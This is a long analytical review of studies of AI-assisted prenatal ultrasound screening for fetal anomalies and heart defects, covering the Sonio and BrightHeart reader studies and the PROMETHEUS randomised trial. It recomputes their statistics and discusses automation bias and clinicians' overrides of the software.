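The images came from 287 examinations at 47 sites, between 11 and 41 weeks of pregnancy, and had not been filtered for quality. Morisset and colleagues chose 250 that showed one of the eight findings, about 31 for each, and 500 that showed none of them. The readers were five specialists in high-risk pregnancy, six obstetrician-gynaecologists and two radiologists, with between two and more than 30 years of experience. All were qualified to interpret fetal ultrasound, but for some it was a small part of their work.

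Each physician read all 750 images twice, once with the software and once without it, at least 28 days apart, so few probably remembered their earlier answers. The images appeared in random order. But Morisset and colleagues do not report how many readers started with the software. If most started without it, practice could explain part of the improvement.

Three experts decided by majority whether each image showed the finding. They saw only that image, not the rest of the scan or the eventual diagnosis. "Abnormal" therefore describes the image, and the fetus may have been healthy. For example, a normal stomach can be invisible when it is empty. At least 79 of the 250 abnormal images came from examinations with no confirmed diagnosis in the report.

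### How much the readers improved

| | Readers alone | Readers with the software |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Sensitivity | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Average time per image | 40 seconds | 23 seconds |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Sonio's latest ultrasound AI module* reported that the company described the change as an improvement in anomaly detection "from 69% to 91%", but those figures are AUC values. The share of abnormal images that readers detected rose from 54.2% to 88.5%.

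Sensitivity rose for all 13 readers, by 18 to 66 percentage points. Specificity rose for ten and fell by no more than 5 points for the other three. The confidence interval for the gain in AUC is 0.185 to 0.253, calculated with a method that accounts for the same readers judging the same images repeatedly. The method treats each image as a separate case, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, as in the AVSD experiment. Even so, a gain of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

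The clearance summary breaks the result down by finding. It also gives the software's own accuracy, measured on a larger collection of 8,745 images:

| Finding | AUC, readers alone | AUC, readers with software | Software's sensitivity | Software's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single stomach bubble, or a very large one | 0.840 | 0.955 | 88.0% | 96.4% |
| Ventricle missing or out of proportion | 0.742 | 0.916 | 90.0% | 81.7% |
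| One of three main vessels missing or an unusual size | 0.736 | 0.904 | 95.9% | 81.5% |
| Abdominal organs reversed | 0.696 | 0.953 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Corpus callosum missing | 0.646 | 0.899 | 97.6% | 85.9% |
| Chest organs reversed | 0.616 | 0.906 | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Great vessels misplaced | 0.616 | 0.872 | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| Cavum septum pellucidum missing | 0.567 | 0.884 | 91.1% | 92.5% |

The corpus callosum is the band of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, and the cavum septum pellucidum is a fluid-filled space just below it. When the cavum is missing, the corpus callosum often is too. The cavum is a routine landmark, but readers working alone scored 0.567 at detecting its absence, barely better than guessing.

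### Why the readers did so badly alone

Part of the explanation may be that Morisset and colleagues did not tell the physicians which findings the software covered. Without the software, a physician reported anything abnormal in an image, but only the eight chosen findings counted. With the software, the same physician saw the relevant findings listed by name beside the image, each with a result. The software therefore supplied a checklist as well as results, and the study had no condition in which readers saw the list alone.

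Reversed organs show why this could matter. Readers can easily overlook them if they aren't thinking about left and right, but will probably check if they see "thoracic situs inversus" on the screen. To check, they also need to know how the fetus was lying. Morisset and colleagues do not mention whether readers working alone had this information.

A study outside prenatal care found no benefit from a checklist by itself. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In one session the students ticked off features from a list and gave a first answer before seeing the software's result. Their first answers were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session with no list and no software. But the students were looking for one disease throughout, so the list could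 not point them to a condition they had not considered. The fetal ultrasound readers had more to gain from a checklist because they were not told which eight findings to look for.

The time saving also has more than one possible explanation. Physicians may have needed less time because the software pointed them to the right structure, or because they examined the image less closely once they had a result. Naming an abnormality from scratch may simply take longer than agreeing with one on the screen. The study recorded only the total time for each image.

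### When the software was wrong

The software disagreed with the expert panel in 12% of cases, or about 90 of the 750 images if a "case" is one image. Morisset and colleagues classify 26% of the disagreements as misses and 64% as false alarms. Readers followed the software in 70% of the misses and 76% of the false alarms.

Misses and false alarms account for only 90% of the disagreements. The other 10% could be "Can't be Analyzed" results, which are neither, or one of the two percentages could be a misprint. The paper also reports the share of false alarms that readers rejected as 30% in the results and as both 23% and 24% in the discussion. Readers accepted 76%, so the figure should be 24%. The 30% may have been copied by mistake from the figure for misses, where it is correct.

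The paper has other slips too. It gives the AUC with assistance as 90.0% in the discussion and 90.9% in the abstract. Morisset and colleagues also say a statistical test showed that reading times were normally distributed, but its very small p values show the opposite. None of this changes the main result, but the analysis of wrong outputs is only a few sentences long and has no table, so readers lack the counts they need to work out the right numbers.

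Readers correctly overrode about 26% of the software's errors (30% of misses and 24% of false alarms), compared with 69.3% for the bare verdict in the AVSD experiment. Morisset and colleagues describe the corrections as a sign of "human-AI synergy", but their figures give this limited support. With the software, readers had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 87.9%, so they were right on about 88% of images. The software was also right on about 88%, since it disagreed with the panel on 12%.

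The wrongful override rate, which the paper omits, follows approximately from the formula for joint accuracy. If a is the share of the software's right answers that readers kept,

0.88 × a + 0.12 × 0.26 = 0.88

which gives a ≈ 0.96. Readers rejected roughly 4% of the right answers. Because right answers were so much more common, those mistakes cost about as many images as the correct overrides saved. The physicians were much better with the software than without it, but there is no sign that the two together did better than the software alone.

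### The missing baseline

Morisset and colleagues do not report an unassisted baseline for the images the software got wrong. They have the data for one, because every reader also assessed every image without the software.

The closest available comparison is with readers working alone on all the images, who missed 45.8% of abnormal images and wrongly flagged 19.3% of normal ones. When the software missed a finding, readers also missed it in 70% of readings, and when it raised a false alarm, they repeated it in 76%. Taken at face value, the software's errors raised the miss rate by 24 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 57.

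That overstates the harm if the images the software got wrong were also harder for people, as they were in the AVSD experiment. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets, including skin cancer and colonoscopy but not prenatal ultrasound. When the AI was wrong and one person, working independently, had disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer sided with the first only 47% of the time. People frequently made the AI's mistakes without its influence.

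The AVSD results offer a rough way to adjust for difficulty. The unassisted error rates there were 23.9% on the images that the software misread and 13.5% on the others, a ratio of about 1.8. Applying that ratio to the Sonio study gives the estimates in the last column:

| | Readers wrong when the software was wrong | Readers wrong alone, all images of that type | Readers wrong alone on these images (estimate) |
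|---|---|---|---|
| Software missed a finding | 70% | 45.8% | about 77% |
| Software raised a false alarm | 76% | 19.3% | about 32% |

For the missed findings, the apparent harm disappears, so readers might have overlooked those abnormalities just as often without the software. For the false alarms, a gap of 44 points remains. The ratio comes from different readers, software and defects, so the estimates could easily be inaccurate, but the contrast between the rows does not depend on its exact value. Difficulty could account for all the repeated misses if readers were about 1.6 times as likely to make errors on the missed images as on other abnormal images. It could account for all the repeated false alarms only if readers without the software flagged those normal images more than six times as often as other normal images, which is possible but seems unlikely.

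The way the study recorded answers also makes the 76% for false alarms better evidence of automation bias than the 70% for misses. A finding counted as absent unless the reader reported it, so a physician who overlooked an abnormality was counted as following the software's miss, even if she had paid no attention to the result. To follow a false alarm, she had to report a finding that the expert panel could not see.

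Some of those readers may have been right, because the panel could be mistaken. Baltay and colleagues measured how much this can matter by scoring students' answers on the same 27 images twice, first against the original labels of a public X-ray collection and then against the judgment of a new panel of radiologists. The share of answers in which students accepted a wrong output fell from 11.4% to 7.8%, only because the new panel disagreed with the original labels about which outputs were wrong. The Sonio panel worked from single frames that had not been filtered for quality, so some of its labels are likely to be disputed too.

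Baltay and colleagues also published the counts that are missing from the Sonio study. Of 2,550 answers, students changed 184 from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong after seeing the software's result, as judged by the original labels. The same counts for the 13 physicians would let us measure these changes directly instead of relying on the estimates above.

### Which errors the readers corrected

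Readers most often rejected false alarms about the ventricles and reversed organs, and most often accepted those about the ventricles, the great vessels and the three-vessel view. When they corrected the AI's misses, most of the corrections concerned the ventricles and the stomach.

The ventricles appear in both lists of false alarms because the software raised so many there. If it performed on the study's images as it did on the larger collection, about 27 of its false alarms, or roughly two-fifths, would have been about the ventricles. Morisset and colleagues name the findings that contributed the most cases but don't give a rate for each, so it is unclear whether readers were especially good at correcting these false alarms or saw them more often.

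The other two results are more informative. The same calculation gives only about seven false alarms each for the great vessels and reversed organs. Readers' acceptances were prominent in one group and their rejections in the other, which suggests that they could judge one finding better than the other. Working alone, they had been equally poor at recognising misplaced great vessels and reversed chest organs, with an AUC of 0.616 for each. Morisset and colleagues think reversed organs are easy to judge once something draws the reader's attention to them. The great vessels are harder because, even when readers know where to look, they have to work out from a single frame how two vessels leave the heart and cross.

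Readers' failure to correct the software on misplaced great vessels is worrying because the finding is a sign of transposition, one of the defects for which prenatal diagnosis most improves a baby's chances. The software's sensitivity was also lowest for this finding. However, the reported failures were cases in which readers accepted a false alarm, and the paper does not identify the findings for which they most often accepted a miss.

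### Agreement between readers

The physicians agreed with one another much more when they used the software. Morisset and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 when two readers rank the images in the same order of suspicion and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The average over all pairs of readers rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The abstract gives these values as 26% and 72%, but they are not the percentage of images on which readers agreed.

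Morisset and colleagues present the rise in agreement as a benefit, since a woman's result should not depend on who reads her scan. Whether it is a benefit depends on why the readers agree. Agreement rises with accuracy, because two readers who are both right necessarily agree, but it also rises when readers make the same mistakes.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much accuracy alone could contribute. Suppose that readers answer only yes or no and that their errors are independent of one another. Let π be the share of images that are abnormal, s the readers' sensitivity, f the share of normal images they wrongly flag, and q = πs + (1 − π)f the share of all images they flag. Then

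τ-b = π(1 − π)(s − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

With a third of the images abnormal, this gives 0.13 for the readers alone and 0.55 with the software. Better accuracy could therefore account for most of the rise. Both observed values are higher than the calculated ones, which suggests that readers tended to make mistakes on the same images as each other in each condition. This would happen without the software because some images are hard for everyone, and with it the readers also saw the same wrong answers.

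With the software, each reader made about 89 errors on average, down from about 211 without it. About 60 of the 89, or two-thirds, were on the roughly 80 images that the software had missed or wrongly flagged, so readers may have copied those errors from the software.

A second opinion is less useful when the two physicians' errors are correlated. If each physician repeats 76% of the software's false alarms, and nothing else links their judgments, both will repeat a given false alarm about 58% of the time. Asking a colleague to confirm a suspicious finding therefore gives much less protection if the colleague sees the same software result. An outsider who saw both physicians agree would also be more confident than the evidence justified.

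The 2025 conference study shows the convergence more directly. Five physicians read 1,453 images with and without the earlier version of the software, in sessions one week apart. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 40% to 70% and their specificity from 92% to 96%. The abstract attributes these gains to readers revising their answers to match the software's output more closely. This is sensible when the software is accurate, but it also leads readers to adopt the software's errors. The abstract doesn't report separate results for the cases the software got wrong.

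AI assistance can make people's errors less alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help during the task scored 25.7 on a measure of shared errors, compared with 47.1 for those who never had it. Combining several people's diagnoses also raised accuracy more with AI (from 75.5% to 82.6%) than without it (from 67.8% to 70.5%). The assisted participants had evidently corrected many mistakes they would otherwise have shared, and their remaining mistakes were more varied.

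Readers can also agree more closely with each other while still overriding the software correctly. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bone disease, radiologists' agreement on whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the software. Yet a majority of them contradicted it in 86 instances and were right in 76, most of which were fractures the software had missed. The 86 instances don't give an override rate because they exclude errors that the majority accepted, but they show that radiologists often rejected the same wrong output. Counting how many of the 13 physicians in the Sonio study rejected each wrong output would show whether many of them ever rejected the same one, or whether only one or two physicians corrected each error.

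## Heart-screening software from BrightHeart: reader study and clinic data

In both of the earlier experiments, readers had only a single frame to check the software's result against. Fetal EchoScan, made by the Paris company BrightHeart, analyses the video clips from a whole fetal heart examination, so doctors can replay the clips to check its result. In a reader study, 14 doctors made about a fifth as many errors with the software as without it. The software alone probably made even fewer, which suggests that the doctors rejected some of its correct alerts. A specialist centre in New York has used the software in 1,253 pregnancies, nearly all with normal fetal hearts.

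BrightHeart was involved in most of this evidence. The company was the lead sponsor of the reader study, according to MedPath's *Fetal Heart Ultrasound Suspicious Radiographic Finding Identification*, a copy of the trial's registration. Four of its employees co-wrote the conference reports on both the reader study and the software's accuracy alone. The New York study lists no BrightHeart employees, but its lead author, Jennifer Lam-Rachlin, also led the reader study, and three of her co-authors worked on both studies.

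### Eight findings in a set of video clips

Fetal EchoScan looks for eight findings that make a severe congenital heart defect (CHD) more likely, but does not diagnose a particular defect. Any one of the findings is a reason to refer the woman to a fetal heart specialist. Rebarber, Zelop and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimising Screening For Severe Congenital Heart Defects on Prenatal Ultrasound* that the eight come from guidelines and earlier research and were meant to cover most severe CHD with a short list. Paediatric cardiologists who reviewed 280 examinations of fetuses with severe CHD saw at least one of the eight in 278. However, none of the findings directly concerns the veins from the lungs, and clinicians rarely detect misconnection of those veins before birth.

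The software needs clips of three standard planes: the four-chamber view and the two outflow tract views, which show where blood leaves the left and right ventricles. According to the FDA's clearance summary from November 2024, it labels each of eight findings as present, absent or inconclusive in every frame. It assesses some findings by appearance and others by locating points on the heart and measuring. It then classifies the whole examination as positive if any finding is present, negative if all are absent and inconclusive otherwise. It also marks the frames in which a doctor can check each finding. The FDA cleared it for concurrent reading, in which the doctor sees the output while forming a first judgment.

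A fetal heart beats more than twice a second, so a single frame may show the valves at a moment when a hole is hidden or a healthy heart looks odd. With a clip, the doctor can move to a better frame.

Judging a whole examination also changes the software's own error rates. A badly malformed heart often has several of the eight findings, so the software can miss one and still flag the examination. But it clears a normal heart only if it correctly rules out all eight, so false alarms on individual findings add up.

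### How accurate the software is without a doctor

Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Fetal Ultrasound Findings Concerning for Major*, ran the software on 877 stored examinations from 11 centres in the US and France. Three paediatric cardiologists decided by majority which findings were present, and found at least one in 311 examinations. Excluding the roughly 1% of examinations on which the software was inconclusive, its sensitivity was 98.7% and its specificity 97.7%. The published percentages correspond to 4 misses, 13 false alarms and 11 inconclusive results. Of the 280 examinations with severe CHD, the software flagged 271, found nothing in five and was inconclusive on four.

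The software in the AVSD experiment was far less accurate than BrightHeart's, but it was trained on videos of only 173 hearts and assessed single frames. BrightHeart's software was trained on more than 90,000 examinations, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears AI Software for Fetal Heart Ultrasound Assessment*, and assessed whole examinations. The test also favoured BrightHeart's software because every examination included all three of the views it needs, and some were fetal echocardiograms, which are detailed scans of the heart alone. The results therefore don't cover defects that a sonographer never managed to film.

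In December 2025, the FDA cleared version 1.2, which had 3 misses and 17 false alarms on the same 877 examinations. The clearance summary describes the algorithm as exactly the same as the previous version's in one place and as similar in another. The different results suggest that it is only similar. BrightHeart did not repeat the reader study for this version, although the software's results can now appear on other companies' screens.

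### Fourteen doctors, with and without the software

Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues presented the reader study at a conference in January 2025 as *AI Significantly Improves Detection of Prenatal Ultrasounds Suspicious for Major Congenital Heart Defects*. The journal version, *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software to Aid in the Identification of Ultrasound*, appeared online that October with the same results to one more decimal place. Seven obstetrician-gynaecologists and seven specialists in high-risk pregnancy, with one to more than 30 years of experience, read 200 examinations, half of which had at least one of the eight findings. Each doctor read every examination twice, once with the software and once without, 30 days apart.

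| | Doctors alone | Doctors with the software |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.974 |
| Sensitivity | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| Specificity | 75.9% | 97.0% |
| Average time per examination | 274 seconds | 226 seconds |
| Average confidence score | 3.90 | 4.63 |

The doctors had to mark each of the eight findings as present or absent in both conditions, so the checklist cannot explain the improvement here, though it might in the Sonio study.

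AUC rose by 0.149 (95% confidence interval 0.066 to 0.232). This interval accounts for differences among doctors and among examinations, and is wide but well above zero. The published intervals overstate the precision of the reading times. They match intervals calculated as if all 2,800 readings in each condition were independent, though the readings came from 14 people.

The doctors' specificity was oddly low when they worked alone. They flagged about 24 of every 100 normal examinations, and no screening service could refer a quarter of all healthy pregnancies to a heart specialist. Doctors looking for eight listed findings in a test were probably much more inclined to see one than they would be at work. If so, part of the software's benefit came from removing false alarms that the test had encouraged, and the gain in specificity would be smaller in a clinic. The doctors also varied a good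 deal, and the confidence interval for their unassisted specificity runs from 63.0% to 88.7%.

The FDA's summary gives results for each finding. The software's figures come from the 877 examinations and count inconclusive results as negative:

| Finding | AUC, doctors alone | AUC, doctors with software | Software's sensitivity | Software's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and left ventricles differ in size | 0.868 | 0.991 | 95.0% | 100% |
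| Hole at the crux | 0.857 | 0.971 | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| Tricuspid and mitral valves differ in size | 0.850 | 0.964 | 94.3% | 100% |
| Pulmonary and aortic valves differ in size | 0.839 | 0.979 | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| Outflow tracts abnormally related | 0.832 | 0.972 | 86.9% | 99.1% |
| Artery straddling the wall between the ventricles | 0.803 | 0.953 | 89.4% | 98.9% |
| Heart at an abnormal angle | 0.786 | 0.967 | 94.5% | 100% |
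| Heart too large for the chest | 0.746 | 0.960 | 95.5% | 100% |

The doctors improved most on heart size, which is hard to judge by eye and easy for software to measure. The software was weakest on the relationship between the outflow tracts, the finding most relevant to transposition of the great arteries. Its sensitivity there rises from 86.9% to 95.2% if inconclusive results count as alerts, so many of the abnormal cases it failed to flag were inconclusive rather than wrongly classified as normal. Inconclusive results could help doctors calibrate their trust in the software, because a doctor who sees one knows to rely on her own reading of that case.

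False alarms on the 877 examinations occurred for only four findings: the crux, the outflow tracts, the straddling artery and the sizes of the pulmonary and aortic valves. A doctor who knew this would have a reason to check those alerts more carefully than an alert about the size of the heart. The reader study did not test whether knowing this helps.

The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's press release, *New Study Highlights AI's Potential to Help Doctors Detect Congenital Heart Defects*, reports that both specialists and general obstetricians improved, whatever their experience, but gives no separate figures for the groups. Spiegelman, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Enhanced Prenatal Ultrasound Improves Detection of Congenital Heart Defects in Patients*, divided the same 200 examinations by the mother's body mass index. With the software, the doctors' AUC was 0.996 for the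 heaviest women and 0.963 for the lightest. Ultrasound images are usually worse in heavier women, so one would expect the opposite. The groups were small, and the study accepted only examinations with interpretable views, which would have excluded many women whose build makes scanning difficult.

### Signs that the doctors rejected correct alerts

The doctors' errors with the software can be set beside those the software would have made alone, if it was as accurate on these 200 examinations as on the 877:

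| | Missed, per 100 suspicious examinations | Flagged, per 100 normal examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Doctors with the software | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Software alone (estimate) | 1.3 to 2.3 | 2.3 to 3.7 |

The ranges in the last row depend on whether an inconclusive result counts as an alert. Assisted doctors did about as well as the software on normal examinations, but they missed at least four more suspicious ones per 100 than the software would have alone. To miss more, they must have rejected or ignored correct alerts, which are wrongful overrides.

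The size of the effect follows from the formula for joint accuracy, applied to suspicious examinations alone. Let s be the software's sensitivity, a the share of its correct alerts that doctors accepted, and c the share of its misses that they corrected. Then

s × a + (1 − s) × c = 0.935

With s = 0.987, a is 0.947 if the doctors corrected none of the misses and 0.934 if they corrected all of them. They would therefore have rejected between 5% and 7% of correct alerts. Counting inconclusive results as misses lowers s to 0.977 and the bottom of the range to about 4%. This implies that in roughly 60 or more of the 1,400 readings of suspicious examinations, the software correctly flagged the heart and the doctor called it normal.

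This inference assumes that the two studies used comparable examinations. Nobody has published whether the 200 came from the 877, but they probably did, since both sets came from 11 centres in the same two countries, covered the same weeks of pregnancy and used three paediatric cardiologists as the reference standard. The 200 could still have been a harder selection, on which the software itself missed more. The confidence interval for the assisted doctors' sensitivity, 89.2% to 97.8%, also just includes the software's lower figure of 97.7%. Wrongful overrides are still the most likely explanation, but the published results don't prove that they happened.

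The scoring could also hide some overrides. A doctor who rejected a correct alert about the outflow tracts but wrongly reported an enlarged heart would still have been scored as correct for the whole examination.

These calculations don't show how often the doctors corrected the software when it was wrong, because a changes little in the formula as c goes from 0 to 1. At the error rates from the larger set, the software would have been wrong on only about four of the 200 examinations. If all 14 doctors had copied every error, their overall accuracy would have been less than 2 percentage points lower than if they had corrected them all. Assisted accuracy in the study could therefore be excellent even if the doctors corrected only about a quarter of the software's errors, as those in the Sonio study did.

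Neither the journal abstract nor the FDA's summary reports how many of the software's outputs were wrong, what share of those the doctors accepted, or how the doctors did on the same examinations without the software. BrightHeart's researchers could calculate all three, because every doctor read every examination with and without it. The override rate would be rough, though, because it would rest on only about four examinations. A better estimate would need a test set that deliberately includes more of the software's errors.

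The confidence scores need the same breakdown. The doctors' average confidence rose along with their accuracy, as it should, but it would also have risen if they had become surer of the errors they shared with the software. That would matter because a doctor who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Seven months in a specialist clinic

Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues presented the New York results, *Validation of an AI Software for Major CHD Screening in a Prenatal Diagnostic Center*, at the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's meeting in February 2026. They analysed 1,253 consecutive anatomy scans of single pregnancies at 18 to 24 weeks. Sonographers could see the software's results on a tablet beside the ultrasound machine, and specialists in high-risk pregnancy reviewed every scan in person. The study took place in real practice, but with far more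 expertise than most women's scans receive. In the press release about the reader study, Lam-Rachlin estimated that non-specialists read at least half of US prenatal ultrasounds.

Sonographers sent clips to the software while they were still scanning, and it usually finished its analysis before they finished the scan, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Jennifer Lam-Rachlin, MD, discusses AI software to screen for major congenital heart* (2026). So they could take a second look at anything suspicious before the woman left the room.

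Four fetuses had severe CHD, two with transposition of the great arteries and two with a narrowed pulmonary valve. The software flagged all four, as well as two others with serious abnormalities outside the heart that affected the heart. With only four cases, a detection rate of 100% is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. The abstract doesn't give the software's results for another 11 fetuses with milder heart defects.

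Among the 1,236 scans that the researchers classed as normal, the software reported all eight findings absent in 1,198. The remaining 38 scans are 3.1% of the total, but the abstract gives an alert rate of 3.3%, which would be 41 scans. Either way, there were six or seven false alarms for each of the six correct alerts.

The false-alarm rate apparently fell during the study. At first, only 77% of scans included the two seconds of each view that the software needs, but by the fourth month more than 90% did. Lam-Rachlin told Contemporary OB/GYN that the false-alarm rate in the later period was 1.5%. If that period supplied half the scans, the earlier rate must have been about 5%. Better filming is a natural explanation. Sonographers may also have refilmed the heart after an alert until the alert disappeared, which would be dangerous unless the first clip was poor. *Impact of AI Support on Completion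 of Fetal Cardiac Screening* (Lam-Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,449 scans at one centre before and after it introduced the software, but the study was designed to measure complete views and alert rates, not what sonographers did after an alert.

The New York abstract likewise doesn't report how many alerts led to a second look, a referral or no action. Its roughly 40 false alarms also can't show how often clinicians correctly overrode the software. The researchers decided which alerts were false using the clinicians' own final reports, which described normal hearts in these cases, along with any existing follow-up and cardiology assessments. If a specialist had wrongly accepted an alert and no later examination had corrected her, the researchers would have counted the alert as correct. Nearly every false alarm would therefore look like a correct override, regardless of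 how often clinicians wrongly accepted alerts.

Defects that both the software and the specialist missed would also go unnoticed. The researchers used follow-up where it existed, but they do not describe tracing all the babies after birth, so a heart that both had wrongly called normal could count as a success for the software. At the usual rate of 0.8%, about ten of the 1,253 fetuses would have CHD, and two or three of those would need surgery or another intervention in their first year. The clinic recorded 15 cases of CHD, including four that severe, so there is no sign that defects were often missed. But these numbers are too small to rule out one or two missed defects, and a single missed severe defect would have lowered the software's detection rate for severe defects from 100% to 80%.

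## A randomised trial in which AI captured images and took measurements

The software in the earlier studies assessed whether something was abnormal. In PROMETHEUS, the randomised trial at King's College London, software saved 13 standard planes and took four measurements during live scans but did not make a diagnosis. Sonographers who used it finished their scans about eight minutes sooner and found about as many heart defects as sonographers working by hand. However, the trial was too small to show whether the software improves detection or slightly worsens it, and experts judged many of the images it saved to be clinically unacceptable.

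### How the trial worked

Day and colleagues invited three pregnant women to each study day, one carrying a fetus with CHD and two carrying fetuses with normal hearts. They also invited two sonographers and randomly chose which one would use the software. Both sonographers scanned all three women, so every fetus had one assisted and one manual scan, by different people. In total, 58 sonographers scanned 78 women, 26 of whom were carrying a fetus with CHD.

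The sonographers who used the software had 15 minutes of training that day. None of the sonographers knew which fetuses had CHD or that the trial was about the heart, but they knew that a malformation might be present. A scan counted as positive for CHD if the sonographer described at least one heart view as abnormal or "not seen" and referred the woman to specialists. A referral made because of a poor view could therefore count as a detection.

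The scans differed from ordinary screening in ways that probably made defects easier to find. The fetuses were about 25 weeks old on average, when the heart is larger than it is at 20 weeks. Specialists had already diagnosed all 26 defects, and 24 of the 26 women had originally come to them because someone suspected CHD, so screening had evidently not missed most of these cases. On the other hand, the protocol ruled out colour Doppler, which shows blood flow. Half of the affected fetuses had an aortic arch on the right, a double aortic arch or an additional large vein. A sonographer can miss these in the four-chamber view because they involve the vessels around the heart.

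### Heart defects found and missed

| | Assisted scans | Manual scans | Difference (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for CHD | 80.8% (21 of 26) | 76.9% (20 of 26) | 3.8 points (−18.9 to 26.6) |
| Specificity for CHD | 100% (52 of 52) | 92.3% (48 of 52) | 7.7 points (−0.6 to 16.0) |

The difference in sensitivity amounts to one fetus, but the published p value and confidence interval both imply that the two scans gave different results for seven affected fetuses. Four had a positive result only in the assisted scan and three only in the manual scan. Both scans found 17 of the defects, and neither found the remaining two.

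The software did not necessarily cause those seven disagreements. Two sonographers scanning the same fetus by hand would also disagree sometimes, and the trial had no pairs of manual scans to show how often.

The sensitivities in the paper's abstract, 88.9% and 81.5%, are for malformations of any kind. That analysis includes one more affected fetus than the heart analysis, but three more detections in the assisted scans and two more in the manual ones. The paper does not explain this, but perhaps some sonographers missed a heart defect and reported something outside the heart in the same fetus, which was counted as a detection. If so, at least one of the extra detections in the assisted scans was a false suspicion in a fetus with a heart defect.

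### What a 25-point margin allows

Day and colleagues ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether a new method is unacceptably worse than the old one, not whether it is better. They decided in advance to accept a loss in sensitivity of up to 25 percentage points, and assumed a sensitivity of about 80%. In principle, software that lowered sensitivity from 80% to 56% could pass, if the trial measured the loss precisely enough.

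The software passed because the lower end of the confidence interval was −18.9 points, above the required −25. The result is compatible with sonographers missing almost 19 more of every 100 affected fetuses when they use the software, or finding almost 27 more.

The interval is this wide because so few fetuses had CHD. Let n be the number of affected fetuses, b the number found only in the assisted scan and c the number found only in the manual scan. The published interval matches

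(b − c)/n ± 2.24 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

With n = 26, b = 4 and c = 3, this gives 3.8 points plus or minus 22.7. If the totals had been reversed, with 20 defects found in the assisted scans and 21 in the manual ones, the lower end of the interval would have been −26.6 and the trial would have failed its own test.

Showing that AI improves detection would take a much larger trial. If the two scans disagreed on 27% of affected fetuses, as they did here, a trial would need about 1,400 affected fetuses for an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 3.8 percentage points, and about 210 for a gain of 10 points. CHD affects about 0.8% of babies, so researchers recruiting from ordinary screening would have to scan roughly 26,000 women twice to include 210 affected fetuses. Day and colleagues were planning a larger trial with several thousand women, which would include only a few dozen fetuses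 with CHD.

The trial's ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* (2022), gives the hypothesis that AI assistance "will improve the detection rate of fetal anomalies". The trial did not confirm this, but its result does not rule out a worthwhile improvement.

### A "significant" difference that disappeared

In their May 2024 preprint, Day and colleagues reported that the assisted scans were significantly more specific for CHD (p = 0.046). In the journal version, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, they claimed only that the assisted scans were non-inferior, although the counts are identical in both versions.

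The change came from a stricter analysis. The trial had two main outcomes, sensitivity and specificity, and testing two outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. The journal version accounts for this by using 97.5% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%, and the interval for the difference in specificity then includes zero.

The preprint's p value was also unreliable because it depended on only four healthy fetuses, all wrongly suspected of having a heart problem in the manual scan but not in the assisted scan. It matches the result of an approximate formula that works poorly with so few cases. If each disagreement between the scans were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so the journal's wording is the better guide.

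During the assisted scans, sonographers raised four false suspicions, all outside the heart: clubfoot in two fetuses, an abnormally bright bowel in one and a cleft lip in another. Later examinations found none of these, and no one had suspected them during the manual scans. Each method produced four false suspicions in total, counting those inside and outside the heart.

Specificity does not reflect this balance, even in the analysis of all malformations (98.0% with the software, 92.2% without). Three of the four false suspicions outside the heart were in fetuses with CHD. Because these fetuses did have a malformation, an additional mistaken finding could not count as a false positive. But a false suspicion of cleft lip is still an error for parents who already face a heart diagnosis.

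With only four cases, the difference could be chance. The software made no diagnoses, so sonographers weren't following a false alarm from it. A poor saved image might have raised a doubt during review, or sonographers might have looked more carefully at the rest of the fetus once they no longer had to take measurements. The trial doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

### The correction step and the saved images

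The software labelled individual video frames as they arrived, often saving several hundred for each standard plane. It then sorted each plane's frames into 20 groups of similar images and took one from the middle of each group. It ranked these 20 by how late in the scan they came, how far the sonographer had zoomed in, how sharp they were and how well centred the structure was. After the scan, the sonographer could keep the top-ranked image or choose one of the next eight.

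This was the sonographer's main opportunity to correct the software, but neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article reports how often sonographers used it. They made about 871 of these choices, one for each of 13 planes in each of the 67 women whose image data survived technical failures. A count of the replacements would show how often sonographers rejected the first image, but judging whether they were right to do so would also require expert scores for the rejected images.

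They do have expert scores for the final choices. Specialists in fetal medicine, who did not know how each image had been obtained, judged whether it was good enough to assess the conditions that the UK programme screens for. The preprint reports the share that passed:

| Standard plane | Manual scan | Software as used in the trial | Software with later quality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-chamber view | 67.4% | 46.5% | 69.8% |
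| Left outflow tract | 67.4% | 53.5% | 44.2% |
| Right outflow tract | 79.1% | 51.2% | 67.4% |
| Three-vessel and trachea view | 74.4% | 51.2% | 65.1% |
| Spine from behind (coronal) | 55.2% | 14.9% | 56.7% |
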